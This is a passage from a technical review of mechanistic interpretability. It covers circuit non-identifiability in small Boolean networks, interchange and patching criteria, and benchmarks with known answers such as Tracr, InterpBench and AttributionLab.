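One study found that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, which explains why earlier corrections based on the component's own activation function did not work well. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with local curvature produced errors above 750%. A version of the study's method that divides the patch into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

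The correction does not help in flat regions. In the example with activation 3, the second derivative is also 0, so the corrected estimate is still 0. The workflow would still flag this component, because Zhang and Wang treat the reliability score as infinite when the first estimate is 0. Dividing the patch into five steps gives an estimate of −0.6, because the last gradient is taken at 0.6, where the function is no longer flat. The estimate approaches the true value of −1 as the number of steps grows. Zhang and Wang's error bounds assume a smooth function, which excludes ReLU but includes GELU and SiLU.

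### The cost of testing combinations

Changing two components together makes both majority and parity recognisable, so patching combinations would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The graph of GPT-2 small used to test ACDC has about 32,000 edges, which form about 512 million pairs. N components have 2^N subsets, and Mueller considers testing them all intractable even with gradient approximations.

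Chen and colleagues go further and call the search for complete circuits "an NP problem". NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. They argue that trying all combinations takes exponential time, but this doesn't prove that no faster method exists. They acknowledge that the claim cannot be fully proven.

Testing pairs of inputs is not always enough either. Noising two inputs to a three-input OR gate has no effect, because the third still produces the output. Denoising any one input to an OR gate restores the output, but a majority gate with n inputs requires changes to (n + 1)/2 of them, whether noising or denoising. The number of groups of that size grows exponentially with n.

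Second derivatives can sometimes replace joint patches. Zhang and Wang point out that when two components change together, the Hessian adds a term for their interaction. For an OR gate computed as x + y − xy, with both inputs at 1, the gradient is 0 for each input, but the second derivative with respect to x and y is −1. This gives the correct estimate of −1 for removing both. Calculating these terms for all pairs of n components takes on the order of n² Hessian products. The method also depends on how the network implements the gate. If the gate is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), all the second derivatives at that point are 0, and only a joint patch will reveal the effect of removing both inputs.

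Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. For majority of three, removing one input makes the other two necessary, so a second round of single removals finds both. Repeating the search after each possible first removal would find all three, but would take about as much computation as testing all pairs.

Another option is to set each of the other components to clean or corrupted at random, rather than making them all clean or all corrupted, and then switch the tested component between its two states. The chance that this changes the gate's output is the component's influence. With ten random states, the chance that switching a given input of a three-input gate never changes the output is about 0.1% for majority, 6% for OR and zero for parity. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of components.

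This calculation assumes that the experimenter already knows which components feed the gate. Randomly corrupting half of a whole language model would probably disrupt so much else that one gate's effect would no longer be visible. Random states also become less effective for larger OR gates, because each input has very little influence, but each input can still be found with a single denoising patch.

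## How many circuits explain one small network

Researchers can test every combination of components in a network with a handful of neurons, but a large model has too many. Méloux and colleagues used such small networks to find out whether a behaviour has only one explanation. They trained the networks on two-input Boolean functions, mainly XOR, listed every candidate explanation and counted how many met the usual standards. Many did, so the explanation was not identifiable, a term from statistics for something that the evidence determines uniquely.

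An explanation of this kind consists of a circuit, which is the part of the network where the computation happens, and an algorithm, which is the combination of logic gates the circuit implements. Some researchers look for the circuit first and then interpret it, while others propose an algorithm first and then look for neurons that implement it. Méloux and colleagues tested both strategies, each with its own criteria.

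### Finding the circuit first

The two-unit XOR network described earlier shows how the criteria work. Its hidden units compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The output is h₁ − 2h₂, and here a value of at least 1/2 counts as 1.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Without h₂, the output is 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is wrong only on input 11, so the circuit error (the share of inputs with a different output) is 25%. Without h₁, the output never reaches 1/2, and the error is 50%.

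This network has six connections, each of which can be kept or removed, so there are 64 possible circuits. Only the circuit that keeps all six has an error of 0. Getting 10 and 01 right requires both connections into h₁ and the one out of it, because only h₁ can raise the output. Getting 11 right requires all three connections of h₂, because only h₂ can lower the output from 2.

A trained XOR network gave a very different result. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with an error of 0.

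The 85 circuits may not be 85 different mechanisms. If a connection makes no difference to the answer, a circuit is perfect with or without it, so each such connection doubles the count. Seven of them would turn one circuit into 128. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper partly by the same researchers, points out that many incompatible circuits remained even after selection for both faithfulness and minimality.

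The next step is to interpret a circuit by deciding which activations count as true and which gate each neuron computes. The criterion, mapping consistency, is that these labels must match the network's computation on every input. Even the two-unit network leaves some freedom:

- Calling h₁ false when it is 0 and true otherwise makes it an OR gate. Swapping the labels makes it NOR.
- In the same way, h₂ can be AND or NAND.
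- Write P for the OR and Q for the AND. The output gate can be "P and not Q" or "P XOR Q". These differ only when P is false and Q is true, and no input produces that combination.

These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 interpretations of a network with only one perfect circuit. The 85 circuits in the trained network had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. A total like this can overstate the disagreement, because it counts interpretations separately even when they differ only in which value is called true. The choice between "P and not Q" and "P XOR Q" is more substantial, because the two gates give different predictions when someone changes the activations by hand.

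### Proposing the algorithm first

The other strategy makes use of those predictions. Its criterion is interchange intervention accuracy, or interchange accuracy for short, which requires an algorithm and a mapping from its intermediate variables to neurons. One test goes as follows:

1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give one intermediate variable the value it has on the source input.
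3. Run the network on the base input, but give the neurons mapped to that variable the activations they have on the source input.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange accuracy is the share of tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. In the two-unit network, suppose the base input is 00, the source input is 11, and we replace the base value of Q, which is mapped to h₂, with its source value. P is then false and Q is true, while h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, so the network outputs −2, which counts as 0. "P and not Q" also gives 0 and passes the test, but "P XOR Q" gives 1 and fails.

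Swapping each of two variables for each of the 16 pairs of base and source inputs gives 32 tests. "P and not Q" passes all of them. "P XOR Q" passes 30, an accuracy of about 94%, failing only the two that make P false and Q true. Interchange therefore rules out four of the eight interpretations. The other four differ only in their labels, and no test can separate them.

Méloux and colleagues applied this criterion to a trained XOR network with two candidate algorithms. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings, which have 100% interchange accuracy and include no unnecessary neurons. Even under this stricter test, neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

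### Wider networks and other kinds of training

The number of valid explanations grew steeply with the width of the network, partly because wider networks have far more candidate circuits. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of w neurons and one output has w² + 3w connections. This gives 10 for w = 2, 18 for w = 3 and 28 for w = 4, so the number of possible circuits rises from 1,024 to 262,144 to about 268 million. This growth soon makes a complete search impossible.

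Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of valid explanations, plausibly because a network with more to compute has fewer spare neurons. More than one valid explanation still remained, and neither longer training nor noise in the training data reduced the number to one.

The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits that is closer to practical machine learning. So finding many valid circuits doesn't depend on XOR or on having only four possible inputs.

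*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a more worrying result, in which exhaustive searches also found many incompatible explanations for networks with random weights. These networks had no learned mechanism to find.

### Trying to choose between two XOR circuits

A series of online posts from 2026 started from this problem and tried to find the best circuit in one small XOR network. The network had two hidden layers and used tanh, a smooth activation function that levels off at −1 and +1. The experimenters trained it on slightly noisy inputs. They grouped its circuits by which neurons each circuit kept, and at first considered only the circuit with the most connections in each group. Several of these had perfect accuracy on the four inputs, and two, here called A and B, became the main candidates.

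Comparing outputs did not show whether circuit A or circuit B better explains the network. With noisy inputs, A agreed with the full network slightly more often than B did, but on inputs near 00, A's raw output seemed to follow the network's less closely than B's did. Stretched inputs such as (0, 10), which should still give 1, did not distinguish the two circuits either.

In a similar network trained without noise, the ranking of the circuits depended on the test. One circuit handled noise better, another handled stretched inputs better, and some outperformed the full network. Training without noise constrains the network only on exact bits, so a circuit that matches the network on those bits can behave quite differently from it on other inputs.

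The next round of tests changed activations inside the noise-trained network and compared the effects on the circuit and on the full network.

| Neurons changed | Normal activations | Extreme activations |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | A matched the network slightly better than B | Most circuits passed |
| Outside the circuit | A and B both passed | All circuits failed |

Only the first test favoured either candidate. The experimenters suspect that the extreme values inside the circuit were uninformative because they pushed tanh into its flat regions, where all the circuits behave alike.

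The failures outside the circuit are harder to interpret. If a circuit explains the behaviour completely, changing the neurons it leaves out should have no effect. But an excluded neuron that is still connected to the output can change the answer if its activation is large enough, even if this never happens in normal use. Almost any circuit smaller than the full network would fail such a test. The result shows that the excluded neurons can be ignored only within a limited range of activations, but it doesn't show that A and B are wrong within that range.

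The final round treated the whole circuit as one component. Denoising it tested sufficiency, and noising it tested necessity. Two further scores, completeness and independence, came from patching everything outside the circuit. Completeness means that restoring the rest of the network in the corrupted run does not bring back the clean output. Independence means that corrupting the rest of the network in the clean run leaves the clean output intact.

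Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but A alone had the highest scores for completeness and independence. The sufficiency and independence tests both involve a clean circuit with corrupted surroundings, but they patch different parts of the network. In standard patching, the patched part stays fixed while the rest recomputes. The sufficiency test patches the circuit, so nothing outside can disturb its activations. The independence test is more demanding because it patches the surroundings and lets them affect the circuit.

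The experimenters then returned to the versions of A with fewer connections. These kept the same neurons but connected them differently, and in some pairs neither version contained the other. All of them had the same four scores, so patching had identified a set of neurons but not the connections between them.

This is a small, informal study, and most of its conclusions come from one trained network with four inputs. But it suggests that testing the parts of the network outside a circuit distinguishes candidate circuits better than testing the circuit alone.

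### Redundancy or weak criteria

If many explanations pass, the network may really compute the answer in several ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, the term Mueller used for two rocks hitting one bottle. Another possible reason is underspecification, where the criteria are too weak to rule out wrong explanations.

For underspecification, the paper recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for instance by requiring explanations to be small. For overdetermination, it recommends running more tests on the network, usually with more targeted interventions.

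When both inputs to an OR gate, A and B, are active, the output is overdetermined, and there are two minimal circuits, one for each input. Exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no criterion that treats the inputs alike, including circuit size, can distinguish the two circuits.

Intervening on one component helps to choose between these explanations. If A alone were the full explanation, switching A off would change the output to 0, but the output stays at 1 because B is still on. Switching B off rules out B alone in the same way, which leaves the explanation that includes both. The search methods that found only one input to an OR gate failed for a related reason. They looked for a circuit that produces the right output rather than one that predicts the result of every intervention.

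The random networks support the other diagnosis, that the criteria are too weak. An untrained network might have some redundancy by chance, but it has not learned the algorithm that the explanation attributes to it, so criteria that accept the explanation are too weak to support that claim. For trained XOR networks, redundancy and weak criteria probably both contribute to the number of explanations, but that number cannot show how much each contributes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes identifiability, which concerns what the evidence can recover, from what exists. Circuit error cannot single out one of the eighty-five perfect circuits, but the network could still have one mechanism, several, or nothing that should be called a mechanism.

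Both problems also appear in language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected groups of 12 neurons, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets of each group. In one experiment, a small model answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city. The group may only supply a constant, even though the zeroing result would normally count as evidence that it helps to answer the question.

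Another experiment used questions that need two facts, such as "What is the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower?" Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question that asks only for the country, which often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Across three models, replacing all 12 had this effect in 28 cases. In 17 of those cases, at least two subsets that shared no neurons each had the effect alone.

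This apparent overdetermination may come from a low threshold rather than duplicate mechanisms. A sum that has to pass a low threshold behaves like an OR gate, because a few contributions of any kind are enough, so separate subsets of neurons can each change the answer. A high threshold requires nearly all the contributions. Consistent with this explanation, the neurons' effects were nearly additive, and such pairs of subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's initial preference for the right answer was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, and calls the comparison exploratory.

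### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique for every purpose. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. They consider the lack of a unique explanation a problem for understanding how the network works. They also allow that this limit may be permanent, as some sciences have several valid theories of the same thing.

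The practical reply works only if the competing explanations agree on the cases that matter to the user. "P and not Q" and "P XOR Q" predict the two-unit network's output equally well on ordinary inputs, but not when someone edits h₂. Evidence from larger networks is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters have circuits that differ in structure but implement identical functions, so the choice between them would matter little. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that explanations need not be unique, but finds that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, in which case a user would need to know which one to rely on.

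Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not current tests can find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't dispute this, but argues that anyone who claims to have found the true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the others. If several explanations still fit the evidence, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one arbitrarily, which for the trained XOR network means listing 85 circuits.

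Stricter criteria could shorten the list. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty measures on ten systems with known explanations, including a logic circuit, a simulated gas and a model of an early microprocessor. Six further experiments each paired a valid explanation with an invalid one that was hard or impossible to detect from ordinary outputs. Interchange accuracy detected the invalid explanation in two of the six. One weakness is that it compares only the final outputs, so an explanation can be wrong about the intermediate steps and still get a perfect score.

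A newly proposed measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six invalid explanations. It makes random interventions on one or more variables at a time and compares the explanation's predictions with the system's behaviour. It also overwrites the parts that the explanation leaves out with random values, which should change nothing if those parts are irrelevant, as the explanation implies. Without this last check, the measure missed two of the six, including one called "XOR leak" that it failed to detect however many interventions it used.

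Thirty interventions were enough for the measure to work on most systems, but detecting an explanation that is wrong in a fraction p of cases takes a number of interventions proportional to 1/p. In one of the six experiments, random values in the excluded parts sometimes pushed a correctly explained system into unusual states and raised its error score, much as extreme activations had made every XOR circuit fail.

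These results are encouraging, but the same team designed both the measure and the benchmark. The benchmark tests whether a measure rejects explanations known to be wrong. It does not count how many different explanations of one network would pass, so it is unclear how many of the roughly 45,500 interpretations of the XOR network would. More than one interpretation will remain under any criterion, because labeling the same neuron OR or NOR leads to identical predictions.

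### What a trained Boolean network can test

A researcher who trains a network on XOR knows the right output for every input but not which circuit produces it. If a search method returns a circuit that gives the right output for every input, but the researcher expected a different one, the truth table can't show which is right. The researcher also can't treat the result of a trusted search method as the correct answer, because that method may have picked one of many circuits that fit equally well.

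Researchers can still use a trained network to find some of an attribution method's errors. If the network has learned XOR perfectly, a circuit that gives the wrong output on any of the four inputs is not faithful to it. If the network is small enough for a complete search, researchers can also check whether the method's circuit is one of the valid ones. This is a weaker test than comparing it with a single known circuit, and it becomes impractical as the network grows.

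A hand-built network is a more reliable standard for checking attribution methods than a trained one. The two-unit XOR network has a single perfect circuit, though not every hand-built network does. The transformer with an OR gate has no single perfect circuit, but its builders knew that both heads fed the gate, so they could mark a circuit with only one head as incomplete. A trained network would offer the same certainty only if training forced it to use a chosen circuit.

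## Building test networks with known answers

Researchers can make a network for testing attribution methods in four ways. They can train it on a known Boolean function, which fixes the outputs but not the mechanism. They can set every weight by hand, or write a program and let a compiler choose the weights. With hand-set or compiled weights, they know the whole mechanism, but the network may be unlike any that training would produce. Finally, they can train a network with extra penalties that push it towards a chosen circuit.

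### Training on a complete truth table

Tritscher and colleagues trained networks on small Boolean formulas and published the data as the University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets*. Each dataset has 12 Boolean features and contains each of the 2¹² = 4,096 possible inputs once. The label depends only on the first few features. In the XOR dataset it is f₁ XOR f₂, so the other ten features are irrelevant. A separate column lists the relevant features for each input, because these can differ from one input to the next. Overall, they found that explaining these networks was not trivial for the methods they tested.

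If a trained network gives the right label on all 4,096 possible inputs, no irrelevant feature can change its label. Occlusion and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline then have known right answers, as long as they use only the labels. An irrelevant feature such as f₇ might still affect the graded output behind the label. For example, the network might output 0.90 or 0.99 depending on f₇ and round both to 1. A method that explains the graded output would then be right to give f₇ a small nonzero score.

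When the data cover only some of the possible inputs, even the relevant features are uncertain. *AttributionLab* shows this with a network trained on just two images, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then split each image in two to test the objects separately. Accuracy was still 100% on the edge objects but 50% on the central ones, so the network had ignored half of the features its designers had marked as relevant.

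An answer key taken from the data would count a correct explanation of that network as wrong. *OpenXAI* (2022), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, makes the same objection. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* lists two main limitations of existing tests on tabular data: ground truth defined independently of the model, and tests that suit only particular explanation methods.

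Training can also give a language model a known response to a known input. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to answer with one fixed token whenever the word "Bumfuzzle" appears in the prompt. They made a mild version and a more aggressive one, which both responded to the trigger word every time. Removing one token at a time gave the trigger word a score of only 0.08 in the mild version but 1.00 in the aggressive one, where higher is better. The aggressive version has a clearer answer key but is a less realistic model, as its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell to 8%, from about 50% for the original model.

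### Setting the weights by hand

The main network in *AttributionLab* finds the colour that covers the most pixels in an image. Its hand-set weights use constructions that also compute Boolean functions.

1. ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)) outputs 1 if the whole number x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. This is the two-unit ramp used for majority. Subtracting one such test from another checks whether x equals a particular number.
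2. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network checks all three and combines the results as ReLU(R + G + B − 2), which is an AND.
3. Later layers add up the matching pixels for each colour, and the largest total wins.

One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. The builders can set every counting weight to 1, or they can choose some at random and solve for the others so that the total is still exact. The second method makes the weights look more like trained ones.

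*AttributionLab* also includes a module that computes remainders. With a divisor of 2, the module computes the parity of a count. For a count of 5, it computes 5, 3 and 1, then the successive differences 2, 2 and 1. It deletes every 2 and adds up what is left, which gives 1. For a count of 6, all the differences are 2, so the result is 0.

The colour network's answer key marks every coloured pixel as relevant. Pixels of the winning colour count in favour of the output and pixels of other colours count against it. Precision is the share of the total attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall is the share of the relevant area that the attribution covers. A method passes if F₁, the harmonic mean of the two, is at least 0.5.

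Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background, a dark grey, and failed when it was black. With a black baseline, background pixels also differ from the baseline and can receive attribution. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered images, passed or failed depending on how the software divided the image into regions. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, so it passed when the test ignored signs and failed when the test considered only positive or only negative contributions.

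The network can also test the common check that deletes pixels in order of their attribution scores, and a version that inserts them. The builders added channels that respond unpredictably to any colour outside the design, much as a trained network may respond to unfamiliar images. They then compared each check's ranking of attribution methods with the ranking based on the known answers. Adding the channels lowered the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.02 for the insertion check and from 0.61 to 0.47 for the deletion check.

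The unit tests by Lee and colleagues include AND and OR of any number of inputs. Their rule for OR divides the change in output equally among the active inputs. False is −1 and true is +1, so the output changes by 2 when it goes from false to true. At (1, 1, −1) the two active inputs get 1 each and the third gets 0, and at (1, 1, 1) each input gets 2/3. AND at (1, 1, 1) also gives each input 2/3, even though AND needs all three inputs to be true and OR needs only one. A method can therefore score perfectly without distinguishing redundant inputs from necessary ones.

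The next table gives the mean squared error of several methods against this key, for ten inputs. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model, and "input × gradient" multiplies each input by the slope of the output.

| Method | AND, hand-built | AND, trained | OR, hand-built | OR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Shapley value, sampled orders | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
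| KernelSHAP | 0.355 | 0.187 | 0.352 | 0.180 |
| Input × gradient | 0.094 | 0.066 | 3.287 | 0.066 |

Integrated gradients matches the key exactly on the hand-built networks but not on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues expect such mismatches in general, because a trained network may not follow the intended mechanism. The trained networks' outputs had average errors of only 0.001 and 0.002, but a low average can hide a serious mistake. AND of ten inputs is true on one of 1,024 rows. If all rows are equally likely, a network that gets this row completely wrong has an average error of only about 0.004.

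Attribution methods can do worse on a hand-built network than on a trained one that computes the same function. In the last row of the table, input × gradient has an error of 3.287 on the hand-built OR and 0.066 on the trained one, so most of the failure comes from how the builders implemented the function. Gradient methods also did worse on the hand-built version of another test, in which one feature cancels another. Lee and colleagues suspect that the hand-built network blocks the gradient completely, whereas a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons.

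Exact answers help find faults in software. In one unit test, some features affect all classes equally and so should receive no attribution. The Captum library's version of DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a baseline back through the network, had an error of 62.9 on this test. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step in the wrong case. After they corrected it, the error fell to 0.

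### Compiling a program into a transformer

Setting a transformer's weights by hand is laborious. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that sets them automatically. The user writes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The compiler turns operations on single positions into feed-forward layers, and operations that combine positions into attention heads.

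The compiler first converts the program to a graph and determines which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into a block, assigns the blocks to layers, gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and constructs the weight matrices.

A three-line program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

- `is_x = (tokens == "x")`
- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)`
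- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)`

The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input: the token, its position, and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the input "x a c x", preceded by a start marker, the model works as follows:

1. The first attention layer does nothing. It exists only because the architecture has to begin with one.
2. The first feed-forward layer looks up each token and writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into the dimension for `is_x`.
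3. In the second attention layer, each position gives a score of 1 to itself and every earlier token, and 0 to later ones. The weights multiply these scores by 100, so after softmax the selected positions share the attention equally and the others get practically none. Averaging `is_x` gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.
4. The last feed-forward layer does nothing, and the model reads its answer from the dimension for `frac_prevs`.

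If "x" stands for 1, the last position holds S/n, and comparing it with 1/2 gives majority. Tracr can also count tokens. An attention head attends equally to the start marker and the w selected tokens, which yields 1/(1 + w), and a feed-forward layer converts this to w. A look-up table can then turn the count into OR, majority or parity. The three programs would differ only in this table. They would be poor tests of redundancy between components, because one head carries the information from all the bits.

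OR is also hard to implement in the compiler. Suppose two rules each give a score of 1 to the positions they select. Adding the scores implements AND, because positions that satisfy both rules get 2 and the sharp softmax gives them nearly all the attention. For OR, positions with scores of 1 and 2 should receive equal attention, but the softmax gives almost none to the 1s whenever there is a 2. Lindner and colleagues proved that, apart from special cases, no choice of attention weights solves this. The programmer has to combine the variables in an earlier layer instead.

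We know exactly how a compiled transformer computes its output, but most of its weights and activations are zero and each variable has its own dimensions. A method could succeed by exploiting this structure. To make the models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the residual stream. The program above still worked after compression from 14 dimensions to 6.

In a sorting program, however, compression changed the mechanism. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original compiled model. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled model used a separate dimension for each possible position. The program no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled models as "a minimum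 bar", because success may not carry over to trained models.

### Forcing a network to use a chosen circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) start with a known circuit and train an ordinary-looking transformer to implement it. Of their 86 models, 85 follow circuits compiled by Tracr. The other follows a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary".

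The designers train the transformer to pass the interchange test. They assign each node of the chosen circuit to a part of the transformer, such as an attention head, and penalise any difference between the circuit's output and the transformer's after the same swap of activations.

Earlier work had used this penalty alone, which allows nodes outside the circuit to affect the output. Suppose the circuit should compute 3x + 2, and the assigned node c does so. Two other nodes, u₁ and u₂, both output x, and the network outputs c + u₁ − u₂. The extra nodes cancel, so every answer is right, and swapping c has exactly the predicted effect. But swapping u₁ alone changes the output, so the circuit is not the whole mechanism.

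Gupta and colleagues add a strictness penalty to keep nodes outside the circuit from affecting the answer. They also swap those nodes' activations during training and penalise any change in the answer. Training continues until the model passes the tests for both kinds of swap on all validation inputs. In their tests, nodes outside the circuit had clear effects in models trained without the penalty and very little effect in models trained with it. The weights were also distributed much more like those of an ordinary trained transformer than Tracr's were.

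The guarantee depends on how one removes a component. Replacing activations with their averages confirmed the chosen circuits, but replacing them with zeros showed that nodes outside the circuits also had an effect. This happens because the strictness penalty allows an outside node to contribute a constant, which zeroing the node removes. An answer key for these models should therefore specify the type of replacement.

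Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, report that some of the public models did not work as intended and some had memorised their tasks. They also worry that two heads outside the circuit might duplicate the work of the head inside it, and that a later layer might discard whichever of the three outputs differs from the other two. Swapping only one outside node at a time could miss this.

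In that simple case, the interchange penalty should already help, because the two heads outside the circuit would outvote the circuit's head when it is swapped. With more components, some combinations never occur in single swaps, so Anders and Garriga-Alonso include each unused node in the swap with a probability of 50%. They did not test whether the backup behaviour occurs without this change.

Their main aim was to make several known circuits share neurons. They designed four tasks. One is to decide whether a string has more left than right brackets, which is a form of majority. Each input begins with a number that identifies the task. The circuits for different tasks use the same feed-forward layer but separate attention heads.

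The designers wanted training to produce polysemantic neurons, which take part in more than one task, so they did not assign tasks to particular neurons. They ran out of time to check whether any such neurons formed. The correct answers are therefore known for whole layers but not for individual neurons. If a method for separating mixed features fails on these models, the method may be flawed, or training may not have produced the expected features.

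### Scoring a method against the answer key

Most circuit searches give each edge a score, and the user keeps the edges above a threshold. The hit rate is the share of true circuit edges that the user keeps, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other edges kept. Suppose a network has five edges, of which A, B and C belong to the circuit. A method scores them A 0.9, D 0.6, B 0.5, C 0.2 and E 0.1. Lowering the threshold adds one edge at a time:

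| Edges kept | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1/3 | 0 |
| A, D | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A, D, B | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| A, D, B, C | 1 | 1/2 |
| All five | 1 | 1 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. Here the curve has height 1/3 over the first half of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the second half, so the area under it is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. The area is also the chance that a randomly chosen circuit edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge, with ties counting as half. The circuit edge scores higher in four of the six possible pairs. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and random scores give an area of 1/2 on average.

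The area under the ROC curve can be high even when many of the kept edges are wrong. Suppose a network has 5 circuit edges and 1,000 others. A hit rate of 100% with a false-alarm rate of 1% is close to the ideal corner of the plot, but 10 of the 15 kept edges are wrong. Precision, the share of kept edges that are right, is only 1/3, so it helps to report precision as well as the area.

Gupta and colleagues compared five searches by ROC area on 16 of their models. ACDC did better than the version of Subnetwork Probing that masks nodes (p ≈ 0.0004), and a randomly chosen ACDC result beat a randomly chosen result from that version about 74% of the time. Edge attribution patching did poorly with a single gradient, but a version that averages gradients along a path was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that this version is as good as ACDC on these tasks,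 although 16 models may be too few to show a modest difference.

Single gradients may have done poorly partly because of the test models. Gupta and colleagues found that these models had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until both kinds of swap succeeded every time. They call the benchmark a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method which fails on such small models will not work on large ones, but this does not follow if the training caused the failure.

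### A minimal test set

OR, majority and parity can form a small test set in which one property changes at a time. The following design is a proposal based on the constructions above, not a published benchmark. Each bit passes through its own unit, so an experimenter can patch each bit separately.

| Property | Networks | Answer to record in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | OR of two, three and five bits | With all bits on, the output changes only when all are removed |
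| Coalition size | Five bits and a threshold t from 1 to 5 | With all bits on, it takes 6 − t removals to change the output; with all off, it takes t restorations |
| Cancellation | Parity of two and three bits, and a plain sum | A second removal adds to the first in the sum and undoes it in parity |
| Neuron sharing | OR, majority and parity from shared units, then from separate units | The outputs are identical, and the read-out weights give the edges |
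| Input distribution | The three-bit networks on all eight inputs, on 111 and 000 only, and on inputs with x₁ = x₂ | Which bits and units can change the output on those inputs |

For the sharing test, three hidden units are enough to compute all three functions of three bits. They are h₁ = ReLU(S), h₂ = ReLU(S − 1) and h₃ = ReLU(S − 2), with these read-out weights:

| Output | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
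| OR | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Majority | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Parity | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Seven of the nine read-out edges are in use. On input 111, the units output 3, 2 and 1, so h₁ is the most active unit even though majority does not use it. A method that measures activity instead of contribution will give the unused edge from h₁ to majority a high score. In the comparison network, each function has its own copies of the units it needs, for a total of seven units. If a method does well on the separate units but badly on the shared ones, the sharing is the likely cause.

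The correct answer for an attribution test can depend on the input distribution as well as the network. If x₁ always equals x₂, three-bit parity equals x₃ and majority equals x₁. A proposed parity circuit that ignores x₁ and x₂ is then right on every test input, even though the network still has connections from both bits. The answer key should list the network's connections separately from the bits that affect its output on the chosen inputs. The test set also needs enough examples of rare outputs, or a network that fails on the one input that makes a large AND true will pass as correct.

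Redundant parts need more than one definition of a correct answer. At 111, the main candidates are:

| Definition | OR | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contributing inputs | All three | All three | All three |
| Minimal sufficient sets | Any one | Any two | All three |
| Equal shares | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 each | 1/2 each | 1 each |

*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann and Chockler, 2025) uses the last definition as its answer key. In its usual form, an input's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must be changed, while keeping the output the same, so that flipping this input would change the output. At 111, k is 2 for OR, because the other two bits must be switched off first. It is 1 for majority and 0 for parity.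 Unlike equal shares, responsibility distinguishes all three functions.

Armoni-Friedmann and Chockler give a fast exact algorithm for formulas in which each variable appears only once. Majority and parity can't be written this way using only AND, OR and NOT, but with three bits one can try every change to the input.

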